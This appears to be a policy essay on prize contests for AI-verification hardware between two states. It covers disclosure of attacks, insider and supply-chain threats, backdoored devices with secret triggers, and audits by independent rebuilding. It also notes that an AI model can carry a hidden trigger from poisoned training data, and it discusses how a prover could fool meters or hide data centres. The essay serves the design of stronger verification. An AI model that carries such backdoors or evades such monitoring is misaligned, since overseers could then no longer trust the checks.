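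A prize organiser can make the same distinction by encouraging as many attacks as possible and deciding separately who can read them. Recent cases in cryptography show three ways to handle the results.

| Policy | Example | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | SIKE, in public about a week after the prize claim | Everyone can check the attack and learn from it | A cheat can use it on equipment already installed |
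| Delayed publication | HAWK, whose designers learned of the attack in June, before publication on 28 July | Builders get time to respond | Someone else may find the flaw during the delay |
| Closed judging | The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 | Few people learn the method | Outsiders can't check the flaw or the repair |

The delay worked well for HAWK. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result about five hours after it was published, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 12 hours after that. They could act so fast because they had already had weeks to study the attack.

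Closed judging poses a danger in AI verification that is much less serious in commercial software. A software company and its customers both want flaws repaired. Under an agreement between two states, each depends on the devices in the other's data centres and may be tempted to cheat the devices in its own. If CAISI's judges learned of a flaw and kept it to themselves, American operators could exploit it while China kept trusting the device. China would suspect this even if it never happened. For a device in use, both governments should receive every report on the same day.

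The finder could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the report, as a prover does for its computing jobs, and use it later to prove when the report was written.

Full publication is clearly best while a device is still a prototype, because no one depends on it yet and rival engineers need the evidence. It also lets builders train their detectors on each new disguise. Once devices are in service, publication should wait until the two sides have repaired them, with a fixed limit of perhaps six months so that neither can delay forever. Until then, they could recompute more jobs or inspect more often. Publishing methods for spotting undeclared data centres from satellite images shows a cheat what to hide and may leave the verifier with nothing to repair. Closed judging makes sense for these methods, and each state would probably run its own contest.

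### What contests leave untested

AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, won an earlier NIST contest and became a standard in 2001. Its mathematics has held up very well. Even the improved attack that Claude found in 2026 works only on a weakened version with seven of the ten rounds of scrambling, and it would still take far too much computation to be practical. Many of the fastest programs that run AES have been less secure, because they look up values in tables and the time each lookup takes can help an attacker work out the key. The contest concentrated expert attention on the cipher, but this weakness was in the software, and evaluators had wrongly believed that table lookups were safe from timing attacks.

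AI verification has few people to spare for problems that prize competitions overlook. If a $1 million prize for workload classification attracted 15 of the field's roughly 50 specialists, they would work on improving detection rates on recorded power traces, leaving fewer people to study how meters get from the factory to the data centre or who guards them at night.

Contests seldom test whether an attacker could coerce staff or corrupt suppliers, because an organiser can't let a red team threaten a real employee, and corrupting a supplier might take years. IFP acknowledges that if blackmailing an employee or secretly altering the hardware could compromise a system, an actual red team will probably not reveal the problem, but it argues that a conceptual review might.

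In a conceptual review, experts study the design on paper and ask what would happen if one of its assumptions failed. For example, they might ask whether the other safeguards would still expose cheating if one guard took a bribe or one factory installed a different component. IFP thinks these reviews could also help organisers decide how to build the grand challenge's clusters. The reviews cost little compared with a cluster and can cover attacks that would be illegal to carry out. But their quality depends on the reviewers' imagination, and no score shows when the reviewers have missed something.

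An organiser could combine the two approaches by giving attackers an advantage they could not legally obtain themselves. One red team might get a guard's help, another might have a single altered part included in a delivery, and a third might get no help. If the first team succeeds easily and the third fails, the builders learn how much of their security depends on the guard. Raspberry Pi did something similar when it switched off one of its chip's protections.

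Undeclared sites are harder to include in a prize competition, and they limit the value of better monitoring at declared sites, because a cheater will choose the easier route. If the meters in declared buildings would catch secret training 99% of the time, but the verifier has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden building, the cheater will use the hidden building. Another prize that raised the 99% to 99.9% would not make the cheater more likely to be caught.

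IFP would leave the search for hidden sites to intelligence agencies, and compares that search to tracking nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also expects these intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if governments want a deal before the technical tools are ready.

A defender of prizes could answer that contests needn't draw on the existing field if organisers recruit outside it. Funders can also use grants to pay for work on insiders and supply chains before they announce a prize on another topic.

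### Winning with a compromised design

A hostile entrant could submit a device with a weakness that only its designer knows about. If the device won, it might then be installed in every data centre covered by an agreement.

Dual EC is the best-known case of a standard suspected of containing a planted weakness. The National Security Agency developed this method of generating random numbers, and NIST standardised it in 2006. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could also have created a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the agency had done so, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Dual EC had not been chosen through an open competition, and advisers who reviewed the case for NIST strongly encouraged holding such competitions where appropriate.

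An open contest accepts designs from strangers, who could plant a weakness with a hidden trigger that testing can't rule out. For example, a meter might work perfectly until it receives a secret 64-bit signal. A laboratory trying a million signals a second would need about 585,000 years to try every possible one. Public scrutiny makes planting a weakness harder, since every rival team has a reason to find it.

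A better safeguard is to have other people build the device again:

1. The winner publishes the complete design and explains the choice of every constant and component.
2. Each state appoints a team with no connection to the winner. The teams build the device from the published design, using parts they have bought themselves.
3. The organiser runs the original and both rebuilt devices on the same inputs and investigates any difference.
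4. Auditors from both states examine the design itself.

Devices rebuilt from the winner's published design would reproduce any weakness in that design, even though they would leave out any secret part the winner had added to its own units. This is why the audit of the design matters. Two honest teams could have built the Dual EC random number generator from its specification and obtained identical results. The sign of a problem was that nobody could explain where its constants came from.

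Somebody also has to check the manufactured units. If a manufacturer has tampered with 5% of them, taking apart 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered unit. At $20,000 each, this would destroy $1.2 million worth of enclosures. For power meters, the states could avoid some of this expense by putting two on each cable, one made by each country, and comparing the readings. A cheater would then have to make both meters give the same false reading.

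Any device added to a data centre gives attackers another way in. IFP warns of a trade-off between making a data centre fully verifiable and making it fully secure, because some verification equipment could help spies or disloyal staff. A planted weakness could therefore let a verifier steal model weights, as well as let a prover cheat. Auditors should examine what a device can send out as carefully as what it measures.

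Rebuilding is least useful for AI inspectors. IFP notes that a model can contain a hidden trigger because somebody poisoned its training data, or because one arose by accident during training. A second team that trained a model on the same data could reproduce the trigger.

Audits may also take longer than the design work. Other people could confirm the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), stresses the contrast with the AES result published the same day, which was much harder to check. Claude needed a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. Searching for a planted weakness is harder still, because there may be nothing to find. A sponsor who offers $1 million for a design should be prepared to spend at least as much again on people who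 try to prove that it contains a planted weakness.
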